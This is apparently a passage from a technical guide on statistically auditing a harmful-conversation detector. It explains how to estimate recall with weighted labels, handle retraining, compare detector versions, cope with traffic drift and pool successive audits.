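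This works for a target fixed in advance. An operator who wants to choose among the listed thresholds later needs a valid bound for every one, so the tests have to share the 5% chance of error. With ten thresholds, showing that elusion is below 0.5% would take 1,058 clean labels for each threshold instead of 598. For operators who want to adjust the threshold as labels accumulate, *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a limit on the missed share that holds at every sample size.

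### Retraining on the misses

Developers can use the missed harms found in an audit as training examples, but the sample is then unsuitable for testing the improved detector. The example audit found 25 missed harms. If the developers' only change was to make the detector flag exact copies of those 25 conversations, its recall would be 100% on the old sample but 6,025 / 8,000, or 75.3%, in the collection.

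Real retraining would also catch some similar conversations, but the old sample couldn't show how many. The same problem arises if someone rewrites a language model's prompt after reading the misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that even learning only that a detector failed gives developers some information about its misses. If they change the detector in response, the new version needs fresh labels.

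An operator can plan for this by randomly dividing the labels into two parts before anyone sees them. Developers study one part, and the auditor keeps the other for a single test of the final version. If that version fails, the second part also becomes training material, and the next test needs a new sample. An operator who expects several rounds can allow a risk of 2.5% in the first, 1.25% in the second and so on, which keeps the total below 5%.

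### Reusing labels for a new detector

An audit label describes a conversation rather than a detector, so it stays valid for a new detector whose developers never used it. The auditor runs the new detector on the sampled conversations and keeps the old sampling weights:

recall of new detector = (weights of sampled harms it flags) / (weights of all sampled harms)

Suppose the new detector flags 285 of the 300 harms from the old flagged sample, 10 of the 21 from the highest unflagged band and one of the four from the middle band. With respective weights of 20, 47.5 and 164 for the harms in these groups, the detector catches an estimated 6,339 of 7,655 harms, or 83%. An auditor who had not recorded the selection probabilities could only use the unweighted counts, 296 of 325, and report 91%.

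An auditor can learn whether an update made a detector better or worse by labeling only conversations on which the old and new versions disagree, because the rest affect both equally. Suppose an update stops flagging 1,000 conversations, 200 of them harmful, and starts flagging 3,000 others, 500 of them harmful. It catches 300 more of the 8,000 harmful conversations, so recall rises by nearly 4 points. Labeling 400 conversations from each group would estimate that change with a typical error of under one point, while an audit of 3,000 labels has a typical error of 5.6 points on recall itself.

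*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) develops this idea into a test that auditors can stop at any time. Its 95% confidence sequence excluded the true difference in only one of 4,290 simulated streams of labels. This is far below the 5% allowed, which suggests that the method uses more labels than it needs.

### When the traffic changes

Old labels can't establish recall in new traffic. Reweighting them to match the new number of conversations in each score band would work only if each band's harm rate had stayed the same. A new kind of abuse that the detector scores near zero would raise the rate in the lowest band, and the old labels would not reveal it. Labels also go out of date when the policy changes, unless people reread the conversations under the new definition. *SIEVE* (2025) therefore ties each published interval for a violation rate to one version of the data and one fixed labeling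 rule.

Small audits are also poor at detecting a drop in recall. The recall estimates from two audits of 3,000 labels, each with a typical error of 5.6 points, have to differ by about 16 points before the difference falls outside the usual 95% range for chance.

A monitoring rule that combines evidence over time can do better. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) checks every month whether a lender's risk scores still separate borrowers who default from those who don't, while allowing the overall default rate to change. If the paper's model holds, one of its rules averages at least 20 months before a false alarm. But lenders eventually learn the outcome of the loans they make, while an operator learns only about the conversations that people label.

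### Pooling successive audits

If two audits sampled the same collection, the auditor can treat them as one larger sample. A conversation with selection probabilities π₁ and π₂ had a chance of

1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂)

of entering at least one of them, provided that the draws were independent. Its new weight is one divided by that chance, and it counts once even if both audits selected it. The auditor needs both probabilities for every sampled conversation, including those that only one audit selected, and so has to keep the scores and the sampling rules as well as the labels.

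Sometimes the results of one audit guide the sampling in the next. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* shows that estimates from weighted labels remain unbiased if each item's selection probability is recorded, never falls below a fixed minimum, and depends only on what was known before the item was labeled. The method assumes that all items come from one unchanging distribution, so it doesn't account for changing traffic. With adaptive sampling, it is simpler to estimate the number of harms separately from each audit and average the estimates with weights fixed in advance.

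Those shares shouldn't depend on how precise each audit appears to be, because an audit that happens to find fewer missed harms appears more precise and would get more weight. If two random samples of 3,000 unflagged conversations from the example contain three and nine missed harms, the estimates are 990 and 2,970. Their average of 1,980 gives a recall of 75%. The audit that found three has the smaller standard error, so the usual method of weighting by precision would count it three times as heavily, giving a combined estimate of 1,485 missed harms and a recall of 80%.

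To combine audits from different weeks, the auditor should add up the flagged harms and the missed harms across weeks before calculating the share missed, so that weeks with more harm count for more. A pooled figure can hide a recent drop in the detector's performance, so the operator should fix the pooling period in advance and publish the latest week's estimate and interval beside the pooled figure.
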